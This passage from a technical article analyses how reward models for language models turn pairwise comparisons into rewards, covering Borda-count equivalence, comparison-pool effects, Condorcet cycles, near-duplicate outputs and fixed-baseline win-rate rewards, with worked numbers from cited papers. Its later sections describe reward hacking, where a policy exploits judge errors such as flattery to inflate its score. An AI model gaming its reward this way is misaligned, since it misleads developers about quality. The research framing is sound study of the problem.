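A developer who uses P as the fixed baseline will reward X more than Y. A developer who uses Q will reward Y more. If both outputs meet P in a share $w$ of their comparisons and Q in the rest, their average win rates are

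$$X:\; 0.9w + 0.4(1-w) = 0.4 + 0.5w \qquad\quad Y:\; 0.7w + 0.6(1-w) = 0.6 + 0.1w$$

X is ahead only when $0.4w > 0.2$, or $w > 0.5$. At $w = 0.4$, Y leads 64% to 60%. At $w = 0.6$, X leads 70% to 66%. Changing the opponent in a fifth of the comparisons reverses the order, even though the judges' preferences stay the same.

The Bradley-Terry model cannot fit these numbers. The odds of X over P are 9 to 1, which gives a score gap of ln 9, or about 2.20. The odds of Y over P are 7 to 3, a gap of about 0.85, so X should score 1.35 higher than Y. But X should score about 0.405 below Q and Y the same amount above it, so Y should score 0.81 higher than X. Replacing the logistic curve with a cumulative normal curve wouldn't help, because comparisons with P rank X higher and comparisons with Q rank Y higher.

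### Bradley-Terry fitting ranks outputs by average win rate

Developers fit reward models to such data anyway, and the fitted model has to rank X and Y in some order. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that applies voting theory to preference learning, gives a theorem for determining that order.

Fix one prompt. Let $d(z)$ be the share of output $z$ in the comparison pool, so that $z$ turns up as the opponent with that frequency. The average win rate of an output $y$ over the pool is

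$$B(y) = \sum_z d(z)\,P(y \text{ beats } z)$$

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to each output. Under those assumptions, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives $y$ a higher reward than $y'$ exactly when $B(y)$ is greater than $B(y')$.

The proof starts with what happens when training changes a single score. Each comparison of $y$ with $z$ pushes $y$'s score up if $y$ wins more often than the reward model predicts, and down if it wins less often. The derivative of the loss shows that the strength of the push is the actual win probability minus the predicted one. At the best fit, the pushes on every output cancel out, which means that its actual average win rate equals its predicted average win rate:

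$$B(y) = \sum_z d(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

Let $f(t) = \sum_z d(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$ be the average win rate that the reward model predicts for an output with score $t$. The same function applies to every output because all outputs are compared against the same pool. It increases with $t$ because every term in the sum does.

The equation above therefore becomes $B(y) = f(r(y))$. Since $f$ is increasing, one output has a higher average win rate than another exactly when it has a higher score.

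Voting theorists call $B(y)$ the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda. In a Borda election, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, and the theorem, in nearly this form, to a 2009 paper by Anderson and co-authors. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) stated the theorem for human feedback.

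According to the theorem, X gets a higher reward than Y if P accounts for more than half of their opponents, and Y gets the higher reward if Q does. More data won't change this, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data.

But the two outputs must be compared with the same mix of opponents. If X were compared only with P and Y only with Q, a different $f$ would apply to each, and the order of their scores would also depend on how P and Q compare. Raw win rates from different pools therefore don't predict the order of the rewards.

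The other assumption, that every output can have any score, never holds exactly, since a neural network computes all its scores from the same parameters. A small experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues suggests that the theorem can still hold approximately. They represented outputs by numbers from 0 to 1. An output $a$ below 0.8 was always worth $a$, while an output above 0.8 was worth $2a$ or nothing, with equal probability. The output at 1 therefore had the highest average worth, but its average win rate was only about 55%, compared with about 90% for an output just below 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the win rates.

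Halpern and colleagues report that a reward model that computes scores as a weighted sum of fixed features can score an output below one that every judge considers worse. Training selects the weights that work best over all the comparisons, and these can misrank a pair if many other comparisons favor different weights. The make-up of the pool can therefore affect how the model ranks two outputs even when all the judges agree on which is better.

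### A losing output can decide the winner

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and their favorite colors. Three prefer blue to red and two prefer red, so blue gets the higher reward. When green is added to the pool, the three who prefer blue rank the colors blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue.

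If each person judges every pair, each color takes part in ten comparisons. Red wins seven, blue six and green two. Red now gets the highest reward, although green is nobody's favorite and nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Adding green helps red more than blue because all five people prefer red to green, while only three prefer blue to green.

This reversal comes from averaging judges' choices. Unlike the decoy effect, it doesn't require any judge's choices to change, so showing judges only two outputs at a time doesn't prevent it.

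An extra output can change which output ranks first even when it is rare. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider two equally large groups of judges and three outputs, A, B and C. The first group values the outputs at 6, 1 and 4, and the second values them at 3, 9 and 4. B ranks first when C makes up 2% of the pool and A and B share the rest equally, but A ranks first when C makes up 4%. Such a small change is enough because B beats A in only 50.2% of their direct comparisons. Outputs with a clear gap between them would need a bigger change in the pool.

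The example concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of outputs without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities take the place of the rewards. In the ideal case, Shirali and colleagues show, DPO raises an output's probability relative to the starting model by more, the higher its average win rate over the pool. Skipping the reward model therefore doesn't remove the influence of the pool. (The most probable output after training need not be the one with the highest reward, because the starting model's probabilities still count.)

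They also tested the effect on real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four possible answers ran from very likely to not at all likely. The researchers used the responses to estimate how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each answer. With an even pool, the third answer had the highest average win rate, although each group ranked it only second or third. Changing a fifth of the pool put a different answer first. Survey answers are not chatbot outputs, and the researchers selected this question from a larger set, so the result shows that real disagreements can produce the effect but not how often they do.

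### What a high average win rate favors

Average win rate favors outputs that many people mildly prefer over outputs that fewer people strongly prefer. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of readers. The first group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The short and long summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for the medium one. But the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so it gets the highest reward.

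Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case with higher stakes. A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. This majority slightly prefers answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but a minority badly needs to know about it. A comparison records which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often.

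An output's average value to people doesn't depend on the comparison pool, so a developer might prefer to rank outputs by it, but anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to calculate it. An even split between two outputs could mean that no judge cares which is chosen, or that half strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning method can always rank outputs correctly by average value from such data, however much of it there is. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons from each judge instead of one can be enough to identify the different types of judge.

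### Majority labels

Many developers collect several verdicts on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. This changes the result in the example with X and Y. By majority, X beats P but loses to Q, while Y beats both. Y's win rate is now 100% whatever the pool, and X's is $w$, so Y ranks above X unless P is the only opponent, in which case they tie. When every verdict counted, X ranked higher whenever P supplied more than half of the comparisons.

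Halpern and colleagues point out that fitting a reward model to majority labels amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by how many pairwise contests they win. This would also return blue to first place in the color example, because blue beats both red and green by three votes to two.

If an output never loses a comparison, the reward model can always fit the data slightly better by raising that output's score, so the score grows without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prevent this by adding a small penalty on large scores to the loss. They prove that when all pairs are equally common, the order of the rewards still follows the average win rates.

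The pool still matters with majority labels. If X won a majority only against P and Y only against Q, their win rates would be $w$ and $1-w$, and the pool would again decide which ranked higher. Majority labels also discard information, since a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority, and a 49% minority has no influence on the result for that pair.

Some papers connect reward learning with majority rule. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens training a reward model to finding a Copeland winner, but the comparison holds only if the labels are majority verdicts. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and co-authors that RLHF follows pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. A single label is all-or-nothing, like a majority verdict, but if 60% of people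 prefer Y to X, a randomly chosen evaluator will choose X 40% of the time. A reward model trained on thousands of similar pairs, each with one label, will probably average over them and so learn what share of people prefer each option.

### Where such preferences come from

Judges can be perfectly consistent and still produce the numbers for X, Y, P and Q. Suppose they fall into four groups, and each judge always picks whichever output comes higher in their group's ranking:

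| Share of judges | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 50% | Y, Q, X, P |
| 30% | X, P, Q, Y |
| 10% | X, Y, Q, P |
| 10% | Q, Y, P, X |

Every group except the last prefers X to P, so 90% of the judges prefer X to P. Only the second and third groups prefer X to Q, so that figure is 40%. The figures for Y are calculated the same way. In a direct comparison, 60% of these judges prefer Y to X, yet a developer who used P as the baseline would give X the higher reward.

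The groups needn't be different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a verdict but isn't given to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, passing mood or instructions. They tested the effect of instructions with a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which some judges chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They then gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both.

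Developers can look for hidden context by training a reward model that gives each output a range of scores instead of a single score. In the same experiment, one version of this method attributed 11% of the variation in scores to hidden context in the helpfulness data, 23% in the harmlessness data and 47% in the combined data. The researchers gave the model no indication that the combined data mixed two criteria.

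Even a single judge with fixed criteria can have preferences that no set of scores fits. Imagine a judge who compares answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity and picks whichever is better on at least two of the three:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | K | L | M |
| Clarity | L | M | K |
| Brevity | M | K | L |

Output K beats L on accuracy and brevity, L beats M on accuracy and clarity, and M beats K on clarity and brevity. These preferences are intransitive because they form a cycle.

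The same pattern appears when the three rankings belong to three people instead of three criteria. Each person's preferences are transitive, but two of the three people prefer K to L, two prefer L to M, and two prefer M to K. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. If the pool contains all three pairs equally often, every answer has an average win rate of 50%, so the rewards are tied and chance differences in the data determine which answer scores highest.

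*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) points out that a missing pair skews the result. Suppose nobody compares K with M. The remaining comparisons favor K over L and L over M, each by 2 to 1. The reward model multiplies these odds and predicts that K beats M 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. K therefore gets the highest reward. If the developer had left out the comparison of K with L instead, L would get the highest reward. If the developer had left out L with M, M would.

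It is less clear how common such cycles are in practice. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can reproduce every majority preference only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also prove that with at least three judges, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. But this counts even a single cycle among bad responses, which needn't affect which response comes first.

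Their second result is more directly about which response comes first. The probability that some response beats every other by a majority also falls toward zero as the number of responses grows, but slowly. With three judges, a hundredfold increase in responses cuts it by a factor of about ten. Both results assume that judges' rankings follow a particular random model, and the second also assumes that no response is overwhelmingly more popular than the rest. That last assumption might fit a request for a poem better than a question with one correct answer.

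Pásztor and colleagues cite reports of cycles in both human feedback and language-model verdicts. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) notes that random errors by a language-model judge can also produce cycles, so some of those reported may be noise. Repeating the comparisons would remove cycles caused by random error but not those caused by real disagreement. Methods such as Nash learning allow for the cycles that remain and train a policy on the pairwise preferences without converting them to scores.

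### Near-duplicates in the pool

Developers usually sample the comparison pool from language models rather than choosing each output individually. These models tend to give the same few answers in many different wordings, and each rewording adds to that answer's weight in the pool.

In the example with X and Y, suppose the pool of opponents starts with one copy each of P and Q. Then $w$ is one half, and X and Y both have an average win rate of 65%. If the model adds a paraphrase of P to the pool, and judges treat it exactly like P, $w$ rises to two thirds. X's average win rate becomes 73% and Y's 67%, so X gets the higher reward even though the paraphrase adds no information about what people prefer.

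Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard Bradley-Terry fitting has this weakness in general. They call a method robust if adding an output very similar to an existing one barely changes any of the rewards. Standard fitting isn't robust even when the data contain the true win rate for every pair, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't fix the problem.

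Their remedy is to weight each output by how distinctive it is. The method represents outputs as points in a space where similar outputs lie close together. An output's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other output in the pool. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two outputs' weights.

They illustrate this with a square that has outputs at three of its corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-duplicate beside one of the 0.375 outputs gives the pair weights of 0.025 and 0.395, for a total of 0.42, and lowers the other weights slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The uneven split does little harm because judges treat the two outputs almost alike. The pair's increase from 0.375 to 0.42 shrinks to zero as the duplicate moves closer to the original. In the example with X and Y, P and its paraphrase would together get about the weight that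 P had alone, and the tie would return.

Procaccia and colleagues tried both methods on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of judge, who valued food, art and romance to different degrees. With standard fitting, descriptions about romance got the highest average reward on the original dataset, but descriptions about art got the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weighted method, the average rewards barely changed. The researchers built this test to show the problem, and they say it doesn't show how common near-duplicates are in real datasets.

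The remedy works only as well as its measure of similarity. In practice that measure is likely to be the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. Two versions of the long answer about ice, one with the false density and one with the correct figure, differ by only a few words. Their embeddings may therefore be very close, and the method would then treat them as near-duplicates. But a judge who knows the density of ice would strongly prefer the correct one, which violates the guarantee's assumption that judges react almost identically to outputs that lie close together.

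A developer must also choose which space of possible outputs to measure. The weights approximate the fit to a pool that covers that whole space evenly, including any regions of answers that no model would write. Reweighting therefore makes the pool depend on the developer's choice of space and distance instead of on what a model tends to write.

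## What does a model learn when it is trained to beat a fixed baseline?

A developer can avoid a lopsided comparison pool by comparing every output for a prompt with the same baseline output. The reward is then usually 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Some methods instead use the estimated probability of a win, which distinguishes a narrow loss from a clear one. With either reward, the policy learns to win more often, but it gains less and less from improving answers that already win.

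### The reward flattens as the policy improves

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the candidate's chance of beating the baseline, $p$, is a logistic function of its lead in score. The slope of this curve is $p(1-p)$, which measures how much the reward rises for a small improvement in the candidate's score. When the candidate and the baseline have equal scores, the slope is 0.25. At a lead of 2, it is about 0.105. At a lead of 4, where the candidate wins 98% of the time, it is about 0.018, a fourteenth of its value at equal scores.

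Suppose half of a policy's answers to a prompt score 4 points above the baseline and the other half score 1 point below it. A one-point improvement raises the reward by 0.23 for the weaker answers but only 0.01 for the stronger ones. Training therefore concentrates on the answers that still lose to the baseline, which is often what the developer wants.

The reward saturates once nearly every output beats the baseline. If all eight outputs in a GRPO group win, every advantage is zero. If seven win and one loses, the loser's advantage is −2.65 and each winner's is 0.38. When the policy is much better than the baseline, that single loss may well be the judge's mistake, yet it gets the largest weight in the group's update.

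Other kinds of reward saturate too. *Correct Is Not Enough* found that a language-model judge gave full marks to 573 of 600 logged outputs, so its ratings barely distinguished the outputs in a group. In *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), 443 more prompts became saturated by step 80 of training on mathematics problems.

Saturation also shifts effort between prompts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) studies an objective that does this deliberately by rewarding a model if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. The paper proves that this is equivalent to ordinary training with each success's reward multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the success rate of the best policy under the objective. With four attempts, the multiplier is about 2.9 for a prompt with a 10% success rate and 0.004 for one at 90%. The objective therefore favors hard prompts,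 whereas a win-rate reward favors close contests, because the logistic curve is as flat at a deficit of 4 as at a lead of 4.

### Why the last few points are expensive

Best-of-$n$ sampling shows how much harder it is to raise a win rate that is already high. A model writes $n$ outputs for a prompt, and a scoring method keeps the best one. Suppose the baseline is one more output from the same model, and there are no ties. The best of the $n$ loses only if the extra output is the best of all $n+1$, which happens with probability $1/(n+1)$. The win rate is therefore

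$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

Nine samples give a win rate of 90%, but reaching 95% takes 19 samples and reaching 99% takes 99.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-$n$'s win rate can't exceed $n/(n+1)$ and comes close to it when the model rarely repeats an output. Ties lower the win rate. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, best-of-$n$ wins at most 75% of the time, however large $n$ is.

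They also prove that the KL divergence from the starting model is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, a bound that is again nearly exact when repeats are rare. The bound is 1.31 for nine samples (a 90% win rate), 2.00 for 19 (95%) and 3.61 for 99 (99%). Going from a 50% to a 90% win rate therefore adds less divergence than going from 95% to 99%.

Win rate against the starting model also measures rank. An output that beats 97% of what the starting model would write has a win rate of 97%, and Beirami and colleagues show that a policy's win rate is the average of its outputs' ranks. An output that beats everything the starting model would write has a win rate of 100%, whether it is slightly or far better.

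### Writing-RL replaces the baseline after a win

In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to write long articles and dealt with saturation by replacing each baseline once the policy had beaten it. They call the baselines "references", but the judge compares the policy's articles against them rather than using them as guides to a correct answer.

Before training, the starting model and four stronger models answered each writing instruction. A judge rated the answers, and the researchers sorted them from weakest to strongest. They kept 1,500 instructions from each of two datasets, choosing those where the best answer from another model outscored the starting model's answer by the most.

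Training on each instruction began with the weakest baseline answer. The policy wrote an answer, and another model, Qwen-Plus, compared it with the current baseline. The reward was 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If the policy won, the next stronger answer became the baseline for that instruction; otherwise the baseline stayed the same.

The average score on three writing benchmarks rose from 82.2 to 84.5 for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 84.0 to 87.3 for one with 8 billion. The judges on these benchmarks were different from the one used in training. People who compared answers to 100 instructions also preferred the trained models to their strongest competitors.

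The changing baseline accounts for only part of the gain. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training without a schedule raised the average to 83.4, which was slightly more than half of the improvement, and a fixed two-stage schedule raised it to 83.8.

In a separate experiment, Lei and colleagues kept the baselines fixed and varied their quality. These are the scores on one of the benchmarks, WritingBench:

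| Baseline answers used in training | Score after training |
|---|---|
| The starting model's own answers | 86.80 |
| Answers from Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| Answers from DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available answer to each instruction | 82.51 |

The starting model scored 83.71 before this training. Lei and colleagues report that its own answers were such weak baselines that the reward saturated quickly and progress stopped. But training against them still produced a final score only 0.18 points below the best one, which itself varied by 0.23 points across repeated evaluations. Saturation therefore seems to have come after the model had made most of its gains. Training against the best available answers worked much worse and left the model below its starting score. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the model winning too rarely early in training.

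The algorithm moves to a stronger baseline after a single win, and a later loss doesn't restore the old one. An answer with only a 20% chance of winning would trigger this move after five attempts on average, so lucky verdicts can make the task too hard too soon. The training reward is also hard to compare over time, because an average of 0.5 late in training reflects stronger opponents than the same average at the start.

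### Always placing the trained model second

In *Writing-RL*, the judge always reads the baseline first and the policy's answer second. Lei and colleagues chose this order because language-model judges tend to favor the first answer, so the policy has to write a better one to win. Using only one order also halves the number of judgments, since each comparison isn't repeated with the answers swapped.

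When the judge favors the first position and the policy's answer comes second, the effect is like using a stronger baseline. Suppose an equally good answer wins only 40% of the time in second position. In Bradley-Terry terms, this is a handicap of about 0.4 points, so the policy reaches a 50% win rate only when its answers are about 0.4 points better than the baseline's. The handicap also delays saturation a little. At a true lead of 2 points, the slope of the win rate is 0.14 instead of 0.105.

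However, the size of the handicap depends on the judge and probably on the answers. If the judge favors the first position more strongly for long articles than for short ones, the same reward represents different levels of quality. The policy could also learn habits that work only when its answer comes second. Training with both orders would expose such habits but require twice as much judging.

Lei and colleagues also tried rating the policy's answers instead of comparing them with a baseline. Training with ratings raised the WritingBench score to only 84.50, while training with comparisons to Qwen-Plus answers raised it to 86.98. However, the judge in the comparisons had a strong answer to look at, so this experiment can't separate the benefit of comparing from the benefit of the extra information.

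### Pairwise-RL rewards the probability of winning

In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*, Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) describe Pairwise-RL, a method that uses the probability that the policy's answer beats a baseline answer as the reward. They train a language model on about 262,000 human comparisons to predict which of two answers is better. During reinforcement learning, this model compares the policy's answer with the baseline in both orders and averages the two probabilities, so the reward is exactly 0.5 if the answers are identical.

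The baseline that Xu and colleagues call the "ground truth" is the best of several answers from the starting model, as chosen by an ordinary reward model. No person wrote or checked it. The policy therefore learns to beat selected answers from the model it started as, and a win doesn't show that its answer is correct.

In a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, Pairwise-RL raised the overall score on internal benchmarks from 50.9 with standard PPO to 52.3. On public benchmarks, it improved instruction following from 84.3 to 86.7 but lowered one coding score from 47.4 to 45.9. The two methods used different reward models as well as different rewards, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the baseline.

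Xu and colleagues also varied the quality of the baseline, using a smaller model:

| Baseline answer | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| A single sample | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

The researchers conclude that better baselines help until the reward model that picks them becomes unreliable. They attribute the poor result from using a single sample as the baseline to quality that varied too much between prompts. That may be right, but using the worst of five answers as the baseline also beat using a single sample by almost a point. If differences of this size can arise by chance, the decline after 30 samples means little.

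The best-of-30 baseline in Pairwise-RL is so strong that, if the judge agreed with the reward model that chose it, a new answer from the starting model would beat it only 1 time in 31. Yet it worked well, while the strongest baselines in *Writing-RL* damaged the policy. One likely reason is that a reward based on the probability of winning still rises when a losing answer gets closer to the baseline, while a verdict of 0 doesn't change. The starting model could also write the Pairwise-RL baseline, but not necessarily the answers from stronger models.

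### A value network that can't see the opponent

Xu and colleagues had to decide whether the value network, which PPO uses to predict rewards, should see the baseline answer. The reward depends on that answer, but the policy never sees it.

Without the baseline answer as input, the network can't distinguish a strong opponent from a weak one when it predicts the result. Xu and colleagues tried to solve this by training another model to score each answer separately, so that the difference between two scores would match the comparison. This model was not accurate enough. The resulting policy did worse than one trained with a value network that received the baseline answer in five of six areas, by 2.3 to 3.1 points, and did 0.4 points better in the sixth.

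They therefore gave the value network the baseline answer as input, though they worried that the network and the policy would then have different inputs. This worry seems overstated, because the baseline answer exists before the policy starts generating, so using it to predict the reward doesn't bias the expected update. GRPO avoids the problem because it has no value network.

### Giving a reward model a zero point

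A developer can also keep an ordinary reward model and use a baseline output only to set the zero point of its scores for each prompt. The Bradley-Terry model does not determine that zero point.

Suppose a reward model scores two answers 1 and 2 on one prompt, and two answers 11 and 12 on another. The 10-point difference between prompts doesn't matter if the policy maximizes the raw score, because only differences between answers to the same prompt affect which answer it favors. But if the developer passes each score through a logistic curve, the rewards are 0.73 and 0.88 on the first prompt and almost exactly 1 for both answers on the second. The policy would then learn almost nothing from the second prompt. If a baseline output scores 0 on the first prompt and 10 on the second, subtracting its score before applying the curve gives 1 and 2 on both prompts.

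Developers can use the difference $d = r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)$, where $y_0$ is the baseline output, in several ways. The table shows the slope of each resulting reward, which determines how strongly the policy is pushed to improve:

| Reward | Trailing by 4 | Equal | Leading by 2 | Leading by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The difference, $d$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-sigmoid, $\log\sigma(d)$ | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
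| Sigmoid, $\sigma(d)$ | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

#### Subtracting the baseline's score

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the plain difference between the score of the policy's output and the average score of several outputs sampled from the starting model for the same prompt. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model beat one trained with ordinary PPO on 39% of summaries and lost on 12%. On prompts that tested helpfulness, it won about 21% and lost 11%, but with only about 100 prompts, that gap could be due to chance.

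These gains are surprising because the subtracted average doesn't depend on the policy's output, so the best policy is the same with or without it. The improvement must come from the training process, for instance from less noisy updates or an easier task for the value network. Shen and colleagues also rescaled the new reward to match the average size of the old one, which changes its weight relative to the KL penalty.

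More baseline samples generally helped. When another reward model judged the results, going from one sample to five raised the win rate against ordinary PPO from 49% to 54% on Anthropic's dialogue data and from 74% to 80% on summaries. The win rate barely changed on a third dataset, about safety. Shen and colleagues also found larger gains on prompts where the starting model had scored poorly.

#### Taking the logarithm of the win probability

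Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, pass the difference between an answer's reward and the baseline's through the log-sigmoid function, which gives the logarithm of the probability of beating the baseline. They derive this choice by defining a good answer as one a judge would prefer to the baseline. When the penalty constant $\beta$ is 1, the best policy writes what the starting model would write if the developer discarded every answer that lost to the baseline.

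If two answers beat the baseline 99% and 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten, compared with the starting model. Training on the log-sigmoid multiplies it by only 1.01. The smaller change is safer because a reward model is unlikely to distinguish such answers reliably.

The log-sigmoid transformation also affects how rewards combine. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the baseline on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same sum, so the second answer's higher harmlessness fully offsets its lower helpfulness. With log-sigmoid rewards, the balanced answer becomes 1.8 times as likely relative to the other.

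Wang and colleagues recommend a baseline that is good but within the model's reach. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of their scores. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that". In their experiments, the log-sigmoid produced higher win rates than raw scores at the same distance from the starting model.

#### Using the win probability itself

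*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies a sigmoid to the difference between an answer's score and the baseline's, which turns it back into the probability of beating the baseline. The method, called Preference As Reward, gives the same kind of reward as Pairwise-RL, but from a reward model that scores one answer at a time.

Because the policy starts as a copy of the model that wrote the baseline, the difference begins near zero, where the curve is steepest. Fu and colleagues found that rewards centered on a baseline led to higher win rates than uncentered ones. One baseline output per prompt worked about as well as ten, unlike in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

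### Does saturation protect against over-optimization?

Over-optimization, or reward hacking, occurs when a policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in the judge instead of writing better outputs. A saturated reward might prevent this, since the policy can gain little more reward once it wins nearly every comparison. Xu and colleagues credit this effect for some of their gains, but they don't measure reward hacking directly.

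The argument is only partly right. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. If $q$ is an output's true quality, $b$ is the judge's bias in its favor and $c$ is the baseline's score, the win-probability reward without noise is

$$\sigma(q + b - c)$$

A one-point increase in $q$ has the same effect as a one-point increase in $b$. A flat slope weakens the incentive to exploit the judge and the incentive to improve the answer, both by the same proportion.

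Suppose flattery adds 4 points to the judge's score. If a policy is level with the baseline, flattery raises its reward from 0.5 to 0.98. If it already leads by 4 points, flattery adds less than 0.02. Saturation therefore discourages an exploit only when the policy is already winning without it. Once flattery has produced a large lead, making the answers more accurate also adds little reward.

Fu and colleagues provide the most direct test. They trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with PPO and measured its win rate against the starting model, using DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. With raw scores, the reward kept rising while the answers fell apart. Asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one policy wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics". These are the win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark after one pass through the data, adjusted for length:

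| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to a range around its running average | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the difference | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference | 70.8% |

During a second pass of training, the win rate stayed fairly stable with the sigmoid reward but declined with the rescaled score. In a separate experiment, two of the researchers compared 200 pairs of answers and preferred the policy's answer about 70% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

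The clipped score failed even though clipping limits the reward, probably because the limits followed the running average and so rose with the policy's scores. A limit tied to a fixed baseline doesn't move this way. The log-sigmoid did much worse than the sigmoid even though it is almost as flat for answers well ahead of the baseline, so flatness in that range can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the sigmoid's advantage may come from the KL penalty. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so the same penalty restrains the policy at least four times as strongly as it does with raw scores. Fu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty also improved the win rate with raw scores. A fairer comparison would tune the penalty separately for each reward.

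Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the value network, which has trouble predicting very large rewards. Their results with GRPO support this. With raw scores, a Llama model's win rate fell from about 68% to 52% as its reward rose. With the sigmoid, the win rate fell less, ending near 62%. For Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better than the sigmoid, at 84% and 81% respectively.

GRPO also undoes much of the flattening, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose four answers outscore the baseline by 4.0, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6. Their win probabilities all lie between 0.982 and 0.990, but GRPO turns them into advantages of −1.42, −0.35, 0.53 and 1.25. The raw scores would give −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, so the policy update is almost the same with or without the sigmoid.

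Saturation doesn't protect best-of-$n$ sampling either, because passing every score through the same rising curve doesn't change which one is highest. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this method on school mathematics problems with three models. As the number of samples grew, the chosen answers' reward-model scores kept rising, but their accuracy peaked and then fell.

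Even with PPO, the curve may flatten too late. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's win probabilities tracked the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 but became less reliable above that. At 0.8, the curve's slope is still 0.16, almost two thirds of its maximum, so the policy still has a considerable incentive to raise its score even as the score becomes a less reliable guide to quality.

Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method did little to raise the best win rate reached during training. It mainly kept the win rate high for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training before the policy deteriorated.

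### Quality beyond what is needed to win

Comparing answers to a fixed baseline doesn't measure quality beyond what an answer needs to win. In the ice example, the accurate answer and the one with the false density both beat the weak baseline, so training a policy on those verdicts does almost nothing to remove the error.

A stronger baseline shifts the blind spot to better answers. Shen and colleagues suggest using the trained policy to write new baseline outputs and then training again. This would make differences between good answers count again, but win rates from the two rounds would not be comparable. Developers of benchmarks that compare every model with the same old baseline face the same trade-off when deciding whether to replace it.

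*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) describes a different remedy, in which an agent revises its work after criticism and earns extra reward for improving work that already scores highly. In two simulated environments, this worked better than rewarding the plain difference in scores, especially in an online shopping task where the agent often scored near the maximum. This would be riskier with a learned reward model, because it would increase the incentive to raise scores in the range where Fu and colleagues found them least reliable.

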